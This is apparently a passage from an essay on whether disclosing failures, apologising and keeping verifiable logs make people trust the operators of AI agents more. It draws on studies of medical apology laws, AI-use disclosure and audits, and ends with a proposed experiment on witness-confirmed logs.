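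The wider evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, a literature review, lists five studies of such programs, three of which reported fewer claims. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, found that only 5 percent of the events that entered a program led to a claim or lawsuit. But 91 percent of the events did not qualify for compensation, so most might never have led to a lawsuit anyway.

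An apology without the rest of the program can backfire. Most US states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy or regret as evidence in court. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found that these laws made lawsuits against non-surgeons more likely and increased the average payment. Their explanation, as Lesaca (2026) reports in *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits*, is that an apology can alert patients to a mistake they had not been sure of. AI operators face the same risk when they disclose a failure that nobody else has noticed, as Anthropic did with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

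Lesaca, a psychiatrist, also cites a 2024 survey in which 78 percent of respondents wanted an explanation and an assurance that someone was working to prevent a repeat. A good log helps an operator explain a failure, but compensation may be what kept patients in Michigan out of court. An operator that publishes its records but refuses to pay for the damage therefore shouldn't expect the same results.

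None of these hospital figures measures trust directly, since a patient may accept a fair offer and never return to the hospital. Strong evidence on outcomes for patients and families has been lacking, according to a keynote published by the Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a patient safety agency in Massachusetts. A fall in lawsuits would also be worth much less to the shop than to a hospital. An injured patient may sue for hundreds of thousands of dollars, but few customers would hire a lawyer over 360 euros.

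### When openness about AI lowers trust

In thirteen experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who did not disclose it. The experiments tested disclosure of AI use, not of a failure, so they don't show that customers trust an operator less for reporting an agent's mistake.

If the shop published an incident report about the coffee machine, some customers would learn for the first time that an AI agent handles their complaints. They might lose trust for that reason alone, however well the shop explains the error. To keep the two disclosures separate, the shop could tell customers about the agent from the start and accept a small loss of trust then.

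Customers may also judge an agent's mistake differently from an accountant's. Kim's students could believe that the applicant would learn from her error, but a customer may doubt that a software agent learns anything from an apology. The customer may want to hear what the operator has changed, such as requiring approval for refunds above 100 euros. But an agent's error looks less like deliberate dishonesty than an employee's does, at least until the operator conceals it. Both points are extrapolations from research on people.

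### Does proof add anything to disclosure?

None of the studies described here gave one group an operator's account of a failure and another group the same account with a record they could check. So they don't show whether a verifiable log earns more trust than a frank incident report.

The audit in Kim's second experiment comes closest to a verifiable log. When it cleared the applicant, trust rose strongly on every measure, which suggests that independent evidence can raise trust in a way that a person's own denial cannot. But the students didn't check the audit themselves. They read a ruling on official letterhead and believed it. They valued a credible verdict from someone else, so a company with a respected auditor and an ordinary log might get the same benefit.

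Most customers will probably not notice whether a log is verifiable. Just after seeing the material, about a quarter of the students in the second experiment wrongly answered at least one of four basic questions, such as whether the applicant had apologized or whether the board had found her guilty. Checking a Merkle proof takes far more attention. Even the volunteers who inspected records in the study by Dai and colleagues missed most of the alterations.

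Someone else has to check the log for customers like these, as web browsers check website certificates, and report the result in a sentence. For example, the shop could tell its customer that the insurer has confirmed nobody changed the refund record after Monday evening. Whether the customer believes this will depend more on the insurer's reputation than on the cryptography.

Professionals such as a large company's security team, an insurer or an opposing lawyer can check a proof and have a reason to do so. In the share-price study, companies followed by more analysts were less likely to hide attacks, which is indirect evidence that expert attention matters. Those companies were also larger on average, which may explain part of the difference. Experts can also be trusting and slow to react. Investors did not mark down the companies that were hiding attacks until the news came out, and prices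 then kept falling for weeks.

According to halo-record, professional buyers still accept a written assurance, so the log's main value to them may come in a later dispute, when they need evidence that will convince a third party. That benefit doesn't depend on whether the log increased their trust in the vendor when they signed the contract.

A direct test would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could show buyers the same agent failure and explanation, and vary only whether the operator offers no log, a log that only it holds, or a log confirmed by a witness. Some participants should be told that the witness found the log does not match its checkpoints. If their trust doesn't fall, they were reacting to the word "verified" rather than to the result of the check.
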